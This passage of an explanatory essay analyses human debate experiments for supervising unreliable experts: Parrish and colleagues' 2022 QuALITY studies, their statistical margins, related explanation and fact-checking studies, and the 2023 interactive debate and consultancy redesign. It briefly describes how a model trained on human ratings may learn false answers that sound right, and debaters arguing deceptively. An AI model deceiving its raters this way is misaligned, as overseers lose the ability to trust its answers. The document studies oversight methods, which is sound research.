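| Simple, first, PS | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 4.4 | 81.4% |
| Simple, first, PSA | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 3.6 | 78.1% |
| Simple, second, PS | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 4.3 | 81.0% |
| Simple, second, PSA | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 3.5 | 77.7% |
| Strict, first, PS | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Strict, first, PSA | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 4.5 | 82.0% |
| Strict, second, PS | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 4.9 | 83.0% |
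| Strict, second, PSA | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 4.9 | 82.9% |

The judges' first answers roughly repeat the single-turn comparison, except that these judges were hand-picked and had more than three times as long to decide. The arguments still didn't help. Under the simple scheme, judges who saw them were 3.3 points less accurate than judges who saw only snippets, and under the strict scheme the two groups were almost equally accurate. The deficit under the simple scheme is similar to the one in the first study, but the judges read the same arguments in both studies, so it may partly reflect weaknesses in those texts.

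The counter-arguments made almost no difference to how accuracy changed between judges' first and second answers. Under the simple scheme, accuracy fell by 0.4 points both in PSA, where judges read the counter-arguments, and in PS, where they did not. Under the strict scheme, it rose by 0.9 points in PSA and by 0.8 in PS.

Under the strict scheme, the proportion of correct answers in PSA rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments, while the proportion of incorrect answers stayed at 13.3%. Correct answers in PS also rose, from 63.3% to 66.7%, with no increase in errors. More time with the story, or the extra snippets, would explain both improvements. Without the PS condition, the PSA results could have suggested that the counter-arguments helped undecided judges find the right answer.

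Leaving out abstentions also hides a small difference under the strict scheme. Judges who took a side were as accurate in PSA as in PS, but they took a side less often in PSA. In all four comparisons, the share of all responses that were correct was 2.0 to 2.7 points lower with arguments than without them. The lost correct answers became errors under the simple scheme and abstentions under the strict one. An abstention leaves the question unanswered, but it is much better than an error if someone else can then look into the question.

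Parrish and colleagues tested the differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions to test whether the differences are larger than the judges' ordinary inconsistency would produce. The three factors were arguments or no arguments, first or second answer, and simple or strict payment scheme. With abstentions removed, no factor had a significant effect on accuracy, and there were no significant interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. When abstentions were counted as incorrect, the payment scheme had a significant effect, but only because judges abstained far more often under the strict scheme. With so few judges, the test could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction.

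### Confidence and the suggestion of harm

The slider also recorded the judges' confidence, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure. Counter-arguments could have been useful without changing any judge's answer if they had made judges more confident when right and less confident when wrong.

Under the simple scheme, the arguments seem to have had the opposite effect. Judges who read them were more often fully confident in a wrong answer and less often fully confident in a right one. Under the strict scheme, they were slightly less likely to be fully confident, whether they were right or wrong. Parrish and colleagues ran the same analysis of variance on the full seven-point scale and found a significant effect of the payment scheme (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). They found no effect of the arguments or of the second round, and no interactions.

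They suggest from these patterns that arguments may do more harm when the stakes are low and have no effect when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, because a persuasive but false argument may be enough to get an unsure judge to answer on a hunch, while a judge who has good reason to abstain may resist it. They conclude that debate on reading-comprehension questions is "potentially harmful to human accuracy", especially when judges have little incentive to abstain.

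The evidence for this is thin. Parrish and colleagues state that the lower accuracy under the simple scheme is not statistically significant. Their suggestion also requires the effect of the arguments to depend on the payment scheme, and they found no such interaction. The labels "low stakes" and "high stakes" don't describe the bonuses very well. The gap between the best and worst outcomes of an answer was $1.20 under the simple scheme and $1.00 under the strict one, and a fully confident mistake cost 5 cents less under the strict scheme. The main change was that judges had less to gain by committing to an answer, and a note told them that it was acceptable not to.

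## What the accuracy figures rule out and what they leave open

In these studies, "debate did not help" can mean that judges who read arguments did no better than judges with only the story, no better than judges with snippets, or no better after the counter-arguments than before them. The first claim is false for the single-turn study. The evidence for the second and third is much more precise in one experiment than in the other.

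### What each comparison measures

| Comparison | What it measures | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA against P | Snippets and arguments together | Single-turn: +1.0 to +5.2 |
| PSA against PS | Arguments, for judges who already have snippets | Single-turn: −4.6 to −1.6; two-turn: −3.3 to −0.1 |
| Change from first to second answer, PSA against PS | Counter-arguments, for judges who have already answered once | Two-turn: 0.0 and +0.1 |

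The comparison with P matters most to someone deciding whether to give busy readers a written debate, because the usual alternative is the document alone. Compared with P, the single-turn debates helped with every kind of distractor. The overall gain was between 2.4 and 4.5 points, depending on how the distractors that met only one of the two selection criteria were divided between those criteria.

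The negative result comes from comparing PSA with PS, which measures what a paragraph of prose adds for a judge who can already see the quotations it is based on.

The change between first and second answers measures only how counter-arguments affect people who have read the opening arguments and already chosen an answer. Some of them may have been reluctant to switch, so the tiny changes don't show how the counter-arguments would affect someone who read the whole exchange before answering.

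### Snippets as a product of debate

The PS baseline already contained part of a debate. Two writers with opposing assignments had each searched the story for the passages that best supported their side, and the judge saw both selections next to the answers they supported. The debaters in the 2018 digit experiment wrote no prose either. If that experiment counts as debate, then so does PS, and in the single-turn study PS raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 points over P. Judges in P could also search the story, so this was a gain over what people found on their own.

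The opposite reading is less favorable to debate. If only the selected evidence helps the judge, the arguments add nothing, and a judge might do as well with quotations from one neutral reader or a good search tool. Two people who pick out quotations separately also don't reply to each other, and debate relies on those replies.

The 2022 data do not show which reading is right, because neither study had a condition with snippets chosen at random or by someone with no side to defend. The gain from P to PS could come from the opposition between the writers or from having people who knew the story point to parts of it. The writers also chose their snippets to support an argument they were writing, which may have led them to choose better evidence even if the judge gained nothing from reading the argument.

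Quotations can also persuade for poor reasons. Parrish and colleagues found that each additional snippet for an option made judges in PS 2.8 points more likely to choose it, compared with judges in P, who saw no snippets. This effect may be partly reasonable, since a true answer may have more support in the story. But a writer defending a false answer could also supply three snippets, as the writer defending the banquet did in the question about Si.

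### The margin of error in the single-turn study

The size of the released data set allows a rough estimate of how precise the single-turn percentages are. Three judges answered each of its 1,472 questions in each condition, which makes 4,416 judgments per condition. The standard error describes how far a measured rate typically falls from the true one by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy rate and n is the number of independent answers. With n = 4,416, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points for PS (p ≈ 0.73) and 0.69 for PSA (p ≈ 0.705).

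The standard error of the difference between the two conditions is √(0.67² + 0.69²), or about 0.96 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so the margin is about 1.9 points. Overall accuracy fell by between 2.2 and 3.1 points from PS to PSA, again depending on the mix of distractors. If all the judgments were independent, even the smaller drop would be too large to attribute to chance, and the arguments would have slightly reduced accuracy.

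The judgments were not independent, however. Three people answered each question, each person answered many questions, and each story supplied about 13 questions. A misleading argument could fool all three of its judges, and their answers would then give little more information than one. If the three always agreed, the margin would grow by a factor of √3, to about 3.3 points.

Accounting for questions that share a story could widen the margin of error further. Miller calculated standard errors for language models on several tests with and without this kind of adjustment. It raised the standard error by about 10% on a reading test with three questions per passage and roughly tripled it on another with sixteen.

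Some of the variation cancels out, though, because the same questions appeared in both conditions. A question that is hard for everyone lowers accuracy in both PS and PSA and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The same applies to a weak judge who worked in both conditions. Miller therefore recommends comparing scores question by question, with a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between them. The error is smaller when the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions, because r is then higher. His threefold increase applies to a single model's score, not to a difference between two scores, so it is probably too large here.

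| Assumption | Margin (points) | Plausible effect of adding arguments to snippets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments are independent | ±1.9 | −5.0 to −0.3 |
| The three judges of a question count as one | ±3.3 | −6.4 to +1.1 |
| Grouping triples the standard error | ±5.6 | −8.7 to +3.4 |

The last column allows for both the margin and the uncertain size of the drop. Even under the most pessimistic assumption, a gain of four points or more is implausible. The best estimate is a loss of two or three points, but under either of the wider margins the arguments may have had no effect.

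The true margin may differ from all three, because the study's accuracy figures may cover more questions than the released data. The release leaves out arguments about QuALITY's non-public test texts, which make up 116 of its 381 texts. If the study used test texts in the same proportion, it had about 1.4 times as many questions as the release, and the margin for independent judgments would shrink to about 1.6 points.

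An exact calculation would have to treat both the judges and the questions as samples from larger populations. Most standard formulas for planning experiments don't cover such designs, as Brysbaert and Stevens point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (2018). The released data include the individual judgments, so other researchers could fit a suitable model.

The intervals also don't measure how other writers would have done. Fourteen people wrote all the arguments, under one set of bonuses and length limits. Thousands of judgments can measure the effect of those texts quite precisely without showing that better texts would have failed too.

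### What thirteen judges could have detected

The two-turn study is much less precise. Its only reported test statistic, F(1,12) = 13.2, is for the effect of the payment scheme on confidence. When every judge takes part under both payment schemes, the second number in brackets is the number of judges minus one, so the analysis included about 13 of the 16 judges whom Parrish and colleagues had selected. The other three may not have completed every combination of conditions.

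A study's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends planning for an effect of d = 0.4. When each person takes part in both conditions, d can be calculated as the average of people's differences between the conditions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Brysbaert writes that an experiment needs more than 50 participants to detect an effect of this size with 80% power. With 13 judges, the power is only about 26%, so the experiment would miss the effect about three times in four. Thirteen judges would give 80% power only if the effect were about twice as large, at d = 0.85.

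To express this in percentage points, suppose each judge answered 50 questions per condition under one payment scheme and was right 80% of the time. Chance alone would give the difference between a judge's accuracy in two conditions a standard deviation of about 8 points (√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.08). An effect of d = 0.85 would be about 7 points, and a true gain or loss of 5 points would have only about a 50% chance of reaching significance. If arguments helped some judges and misled others, the differences would vary more and that chance would be lower.

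Testing whether counter-arguments helped is harder still, because it means testing for an interaction, a bigger change between the two answers in PSA than in PS. Brysbaert says interactions need 100, 200 or more participants. There were only 13 judges, so the lack of significant interactions is weak evidence about the counter-arguments and about the suggested harm at low stakes.

We can learn somewhat more about the counter-arguments from the estimates than from the significance test. Each judge's second answer can be compared with their first answer to the same question, so judges who kept their answer add no noise to the estimated change. A large effect is unlikely, because chance would have had to cancel it almost completely under both payment schemes. A moderate effect remains possible, because the overall change can be small even when many judges change their answers, if they do so in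 opposite directions.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a test that assumes there is no effect cannot also show that there is none. Unsurprising data may mean that the effect is absent, or that the experiment was too small to find it. On the assumptions above, the margin for a two-turn comparison would be about 5 points. The near-tie between PSA and PS under the strict payment scheme would then be compatible with anything from a loss of slightly more than 5 points from the arguments to a gain of almost 5.

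A second non-significant result does not necessarily strengthen the case that there is no effect. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) re-examined 15 effects from a project that had repeated well-known cancer experiments. For 11 of the 15, both the original result and the repetition were non-significant, and the project had counted these as successful replications. When they tested whether the effects were small enough to ignore, only four pairs of studies passed, even with a generous definition of "small". Most of the rest were inconclusive.

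The same caution applies to the two 2022 studies, especially as they share their opening arguments. All seven comparisons of PSA with PS favour PS, three in the first study and four in the second. But the texts were the same throughout, and the same judges gave both first and second answers, so these are far from seven separate confirmations that arguments do harm.

Halsey recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter and checking whether the confidence interval excludes it. For debate, 5 points is a reasonable choice because it is roughly the least that snippets added overall. All three intervals for the single-turn study exclude a gain of that size, so the evidence against a useful benefit from those arguments is fairly strong. The two wider intervals do not exclude a 5-point loss. Pawel and colleagues advise choosing the threshold before collecting data, and a choice made afterwards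 is open to dispute. For example, someone might value a gain of 2 points, which the widest interval does not exclude.

### How much better the judges could have done

Judges in PS scored well below the best possible score, so arguments had room to help. Single-turn judges were right about 73% of the time, while individual readers in QuALITY's untimed check agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time, a gap of about 18 points.

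The comparison is imperfect. The untimed readers had helped set the official answers, which inflates their score a little. They also chose among four options, while the 2022 judges chose between two. If readers who don't know the answer guess at random, 91.2% on four options corresponds to about 94% on two. But the experimenters kept a particularly tempting wrong option, so the equivalent score is probably somewhat lower.

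The new readers had no part in setting the answers, but their 93.5% score came from a majority vote, which corrects individual mistakes. If three judges were each right 73% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 82% of the time (0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27). Voting therefore accounts for part of the 20-point difference between 73% and 93.5%, but at least 11 points remain, and more if judges tend to make the same mistakes.

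The two-turn judges came closer to the untimed readers, but their accuracy of 78–83% excludes the questions they abstained on, including many of those they found hardest. If each abstention counts as half a correct answer, the average score for a blind guess, their accuracy falls to 74–79%. That is at least 12 points below individual untimed readers, even though the judges had up to ten minutes per question.

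Judges in both studies thus had plenty of room to improve with the help of arguments. The single-turn figures are consistent with a gain of at most 3.4 points, which would have closed less than a fifth of the accuracy gap between a judge with snippets and a person who had read the story.

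## Why the arguments did not help: timing, surveys, ratings and similar experiments

Parrish and colleagues collected data on several possible reasons why the arguments did not help. Judges may have run out of time, mistrusted the arguments or favoured the longer one. The arguments may have been weak or needed replies, and some questions may have had two defensible answers.

Most of this evidence is correlational. The team decided which judges saw arguments, but not which judges trusted the arguments or read them slowly, and judges who read slowly may differ from the others in many ways.

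### Time to read and time to check

The team varied the time limit during the pilot. The 55 pilot judges had passed a longer test than the main group, with 15 questions about a 3,500-word passage. They had 60 seconds per question in the first round. Several judges in PSA complained that they could not read the arguments in that time, so the team allowed 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round. In the third round, it allowed 90 seconds for half the questions and 120 seconds for the rest.

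The single-turn paper describes the effect of the time limit in two different ways. Its discussion section reports virtually no difference in accuracy between 60 and 120 seconds, and slightly lower accuracy at 120 than at 90. An appendix says accuracy increased with longer limits, mostly in P. This may mean the very small increase between 60 and 90 seconds, but the appendix doesn't specify. Neither version suggests that extra time especially helped judges who had arguments to read. Comparisons across rounds are also imperfect, because judges had more practice in later rounds and writers had seen how their earlier arguments did.

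In the main experiment, the median time was 69 seconds in P, 54 in PS and 57 in PSA. The two arguments about Si Pond take about 40 seconds to read at 250 words per minute, yet the median was only three seconds longer in PSA than in PS. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments, or read them and spent less time on the snippets and the story. The small drop in accuracy from PS to PSA would fit with the arguments displacing more useful reading, but we can't tell from the timings what judges skipped.

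Judges also had a financial reason to hurry. At 70% accuracy, they earned an average of 43 cents per task ($0.15 + 0.70 × $0.40). A judge who finished in 57 seconds could expect to earn about 23 cents by spending another 30 seconds on the next task ($0.43 × 30/57). Spending those 30 seconds on the current task would add only 12 cents even if it guaranteed a correct answer (0.30 × $0.40). The 23 cents would be lower if it accounted for time spent on the question before the timer started, but moving on still paid better unless the whole task took more than 107 seconds.

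Judges with longer average times were no more accurate. Extra time could still help, since slower judges may be weaker readers who need it.

The two-turn study is a better test of whether judges lacked time to read the arguments, because its five-minute limit gave them time to read the arguments and then search the story. The arguments still did not help, which considerably weakens that explanation.

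Judges still lacked the time to read the whole story and notice what a writer had left out. Neither study removed that limit, and a debate would have little to add if judges had time to read everything.

### Judges who ignored the arguments

After the single-turn experiment, the team offered a paid survey to the 102 judges who had completed at least ten tasks in every condition, and 91 responded. Of these, 51 said they used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading. The team could not classify the other 19 responses.

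Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference in PSA accuracy between judges who used the arguments and judges who ignored them. This suggests that mistrust was not the main problem, although judges had reason to be wary when half the arguments defended wrong answers, and a debate cannot help a judge who doesn't read it. Judges who reported reading the snippets, however, were significantly more accurate in both PS and PSA than judges who did not.

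Judges ignoring the arguments also cannot explain why accuracy was lower in PSA than in PS. About 29% of the judges with a clear response (21 of 72) ignored them. If the arguments had raised everyone else's accuracy by 5 points, overall accuracy would still have risen by about 3.5 points.

The survey therefore weakens the mistrust explanation, although it relies on self-reports from the most active judges. The researchers suggest that mistrust may also have done less obvious harm, by leading judges who had fallen for a convincing false argument to second-guess their own intuitions.

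### Longer arguments and extra snippets

Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument. The share of judges choosing that answer in PSA, relative to P, rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. Each extra snippet raised it by 4.2 points in PSA, somewhat more than in PS.

Twenty-eight judges in the two-turn pilot answered an open-ended survey. Several wrote that they had chosen the option with the more detailed argument. Many relied on the snippets, more to rule out an answer than to confirm one.

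These results support the idea that judges relied partly on length and quantity, and they show that the arguments influenced people. But they do not explain why accuracy failed to rise, because arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length. A preference for longer arguments would therefore have helped the right answer about as often as the wrong one. Length may also be a reasonable clue in some cases, since a writer with more evidence has more to say.

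The team also looked for words that might indicate whether judges had chosen the answer an argument supported, and found none. The most common words in arguments for correct answers came from the same short list ("earth", "time", "people", "ship" and "planet") whether all three judges or none had chosen the answer.

### How good the arguments were

For the two-turn study, four of the researchers reread four randomly chosen stories and rated all the arguments and counter-arguments about them from 1 to 10. Two people rated each text, and their scores differed by less than two points on average. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, while counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1.

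Careless writing is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the scores do not show that the arguments were informative, because Parrish and colleagues defined quality by whether the rater could think of a better argument for the same side. An ingenious defence of a false answer could earn a 10, as could the best possible defence of a true answer, even if it added nothing to what the snippets had already made clear.

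The raters had also just read the story, so they could see more easily than a judge why an argument was sound. Neither study compared weaker arguments with stronger ones, so nobody knows whether much better arguments would have helped these judges.

The correct side led by 0.3 points for opening arguments and 0.8 points for counter-arguments. This could mean that the truth becomes easier to defend as a debate continues, but four stories are a small sample. The researchers point out another possible cause, which is that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so raters are more likely to have thought of a different false argument and to mark down the one they are reading.

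### Whether the writers replied to each other

The second study could test the value of rebuttals only if the counter-arguments responded to the opening arguments. Writers had a reason to ignore the instruction to respond, because their bonuses depended only on which answer the judges chose. The raters therefore checked each counter-argument, and found that 90% of those for the correct answer and 85% of those for the incorrect answer clearly responded.

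Judges who read the counter-arguments improved no more than judges who saw only snippets. This weakens the idea that the first study failed just because nobody objected to the misleading arguments, although the two-turn study had only about 13 judges and could have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not test a longer exchange, in which writers could answer the counter-arguments or judges could ask questions.

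### Questions with two defensible answers

While rating the arguments, the researchers noticed that the questions fell into at least two classes. In the first, one of the two answers is plainly false, as in the question about the bounty hunters. The writer defending the true answer can point to facts in the story, while the opponent has to take facts out of context or lie. Questions in the other class call for an interpretation, such as of the story's mood. Both answers may be right to some extent, but one is better or more complete. The question about Si's humbleness is closer to this class.

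On questions of interpretation, the two sides' arguments seemed more evenly matched, and several raters thought the answer was debatable. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make reading comprehension especially difficult for debate. This makes sense, because the original proposal depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. If both writers make fair points, there may be no lie to refute, and the judge has to decide which interpretation better fits a story they haven't read.

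This explanation is untested, because the researchers do not report how many questions were in each class or how judges did on each. Few of the questions can be hopelessly ambiguous, because the single-turn team had already removed about 6% for ambiguity and readers with unlimited time usually agree with the official answers. But people who have read the whole story may agree on the best interpretation without being able to prove it in 500 characters.

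The accuracy figures for different kinds of distractor don't settle the matter either. People who know the story might favour the more defensible wrong answers, but accuracy fell most from PS to PSA when only full readers had favoured the distractor, and least when both full readers and timed workers had. A better test would be to sort the 1,472 released questions into the two classes without looking at the votes, then compare PS with PSA in each.

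### Explanations of an AI's answer

Other researchers have compared evidence with explanations outside debate, usually to learn when people should rely on an AI system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants decided whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so participants could not do well just by following it.

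On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

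The LSAT task came closest to debate, because one group read a short argument for each of the AI's top two answers. The researchers adapted these arguments from a test-preparation book or wrote them themselves. This group did not do significantly better than participants who read an argument for the top answer alone. Unlike the 2022 judges, the group also knew which answer the AI preferred.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of evidence and explanations. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, with no time limit. The claims came from a data set written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third group read ChatGPT's explanation of why each claim was true or false. A fourth read two explanations, one for each verdict, which the researchers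 liken to a single-turn debate. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

| Participants saw | All claims | ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right | ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
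| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are weighted averages, based on ChatGPT being right about 78% of the claims. People shown the one-sided explanation did as well overall as those shown the paragraphs and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half, but the explanation badly misled them when it was wrong. Showing both sides removed most of that harm, along with much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right.

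Participants who read both sides usually chose the one that seemed stronger. This could lead them to the wrong answer, as with the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated the false ranking and its opposing one correctly put him fifth, but participants in this group had no paragraphs to check either against. In other cases, ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side, which revealed the answer. The human writers of 2022 rarely gave judges such an easy clue.

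Adding the one-sided explanation to the paragraphs raised accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 11 when it was wrong. Neither change was statistically significant. If these estimates are accurate, explanations raise average accuracy only when more than 58% of them (11/19) are right. A debate cannot benefit from its arguments being right most of the time, because one of its two arguments is always for the wrong answer.

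### Evidence without a verdict

In a later, larger comparison at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers who could search the web checked sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's AI model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. On these, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people were right more often.

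The experiment had ten groups of about 72 participants. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The "AI Debate" group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not.

| Participants saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
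| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two opposing outputs of this kind | 64.9% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved on working alone (p = 0.023). With nine such comparisons, this one result could easily be due to chance. The evidence that quotations helped more than the debate format is stronger (p = 0.003). But quotations alone were not significantly better than quotations with one-sided reasoning, so the experiment does not show that reasoning does harm in general.

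The debate condition in Jain and colleagues' experiment was a weak version of debate. They had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and participants were given twice as much text as in the next longest condition. Participants who read the debates did no better than unaided participants when the AI's own verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong, so they may have ignored the arguments, as some judges did in the 2022 experiments.

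In a later round, with people who had more practice, unaided accuracy on these sentences rose to 74.1%, and quotations no longer helped. Showing the AI's complete output and its confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Quotations also brought no significant gain when the researchers paid participants a bonus for accuracy. Snippets may also not have helped the more skilled judges of the two-turn study, but nobody tested this.

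Some assistance works mainly by suggesting answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a method called top-2 assistance on questions where the AI had low confidence. It raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. People gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions and seldom by catching the AI's mistakes. The 2022 judges chose between only two answers in every condition, so arguments could not help them by narrowing the choice.

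Evidence without persuasion did at least as well as two-sided argument in both fact-checking experiments, but it was clearly better only in DeepMind's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls evidence-focused assistance a promising starting point, but recommends testing it on answers that a model gets wrong with high confidence. DeepMind selected low-confidence sentences, which can leave out those answers, where a human supervisor most needs help.

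## The 2023 redesign: longer debates and a judge who asks questions

Parrish and colleagues finished their second study without a firm explanation for why debate had failed, and the New York University group then changed most of the experiment. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, still took their questions from QuALITY, but they hid the story from the judges and let them question the debaters for as many rounds as they liked. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which they questioned a single expert who had to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

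### Three explanations for the earlier failure

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates worked and the earlier ones did not. One is that the 2022 debates had a fixed last turn, in which a writer could make a false claim knowing that nobody would answer it. The opening arguments in the two-turn study had the same problem, because their writers had produced them for an experiment without rebuttals. In the 2023 format, the judge decides when to stop, so a debater tempted to lie has to assume that the opponent will get another turn. Michael and colleagues expect this to make the arguments more truthful and to give the judge a better reason to rely on them. If they are right, even a debate that ends early should benefit, because the possibility of another round matters more than the number of rounds.

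More rounds could also help a dishonest debater. In debates about physics puzzles in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument with many steps, and neither side could show which step was wrong. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem with stories, perhaps because a debater can often answer a false claim about a story by quoting from it.

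In 2023, the judge could also question the debaters, for example to ask what a quotation referred to or to see the sentences around it. A judge in 2022 who did not understand an argument could only reread it or search the story. The questions also showed the 2023 debaters which way the judge was leaning. In its pilots, the group had tried debates without judge questions, in which the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Judges were left with basic confusions, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story. These observations are informal and come without accuracy figures, but they are the study's only direct comparison between debates with and without questions.

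The last explanation is that judges who can search the story may learn so much from it that the arguments add little, and may then pay little attention to them. Michael and colleagues therefore showed their judges only the excerpts that debaters quoted. They say the earlier judges had 90 seconds with the story, but judges in the two-turn study had five minutes per answer. The extra time strengthens the explanation, if anything, because those judges could find out more for themselves.

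However, the single-turn survey gives little evidence that judges ignored the arguments. More plausibly, they read the arguments but learned little beyond what the snippets and a quick search had already shown.

### How the debates worked

The judge began by reading the question and the two answers and estimating the probability that each was correct. In 91% of debates, this first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so the judges started with almost no idea which was right. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns.

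Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotations, which appeared in yellow so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge saw the debaters' texts only when both had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who they were.

Before each new round, the judge wrote questions or comments, updated the probabilities and chose whether to continue. The judge's final score was

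log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% scores −1 before the penalty. Putting 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15, and putting 90% on the wrong one scores −3.32. With this kind of rule, judges get the best average score by reporting the probability they really believe.

The judge's penalty of 0.05 per round stopped debates from continuing until the debaters had quoted the whole story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. For a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the penalty if it raises their confidence to about 92%, while a judge who is 50% sure needs to reach about 63%. Debaters had no such penalty because it would have encouraged anyone who expected to lose to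 lose quickly.

The university paid participants by the hour and ranked them by average score, so judges no longer had a financial reason to hurry.

The 19 participants both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument. They met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, so the judges learned from experience in both roles.

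The questions were also different. Michael and colleagues took them from QuALITY's hard subset and used only those about science fiction stories. They kept a question only if every untimed reader had answered it correctly and the readers had marked it as needing more than a sentence or two of context. These filters should have removed many questions that were ambiguous or could be answered from a single quotation.

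### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as their baseline to find out whether the opponent made a difference. The judge sees both answers and knows which one the expert, or consultant, supports, but not whether it is right. A consultant who refused to answer questions would therefore look dishonest. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge received the same amount of text per round in both formats.

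*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give answers that sound right but are false. Consultancy is deliberately pessimistic because the expert tries to deceive the judge in half of the sessions. A real model might give correct answers much more than half the time.

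### The same question in a debate and a consultancy

Michael and colleagues publish several transcripts chosen to illustrate particular points. One debate concerns *The Cool War*, a science-fiction story about a Russian spy called Pashkov. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

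The honest debater opened with the Cubans' arrest over a cache of weapons and their complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. The opponent quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance near the United States. The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer, explaining that the honest debater had not mentioned weapons. The judge asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov and told the opponent to quote more of the conversation with the Cubans.

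The honest debater pointed out that the quotation did mention weapons, and added another in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge admitted the mistake, moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked how the framing had worked. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car. The opponent finally supplied part of the conversation that the judge had requested, which showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice. The judge finished at 99% for the correct answer.

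This judge would have been wrong after one round, partly because of a misreading that became apparent only when the judge explained it. Counter-arguments written in advance could not have corrected the misreading, because their writers would not have known about it.

Another judge discussed the same question with a consultant defending the wrong answer. Over 11 turns, the judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a summary of the plot, and the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant cooperated and even mentioned the arrest, but never mentioned the invoice in the stolen car. The judge ended up assigning 60% probability to the wrong answer.

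### The results and their margin of error

Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, in place of the human experts. The judges were human throughout.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
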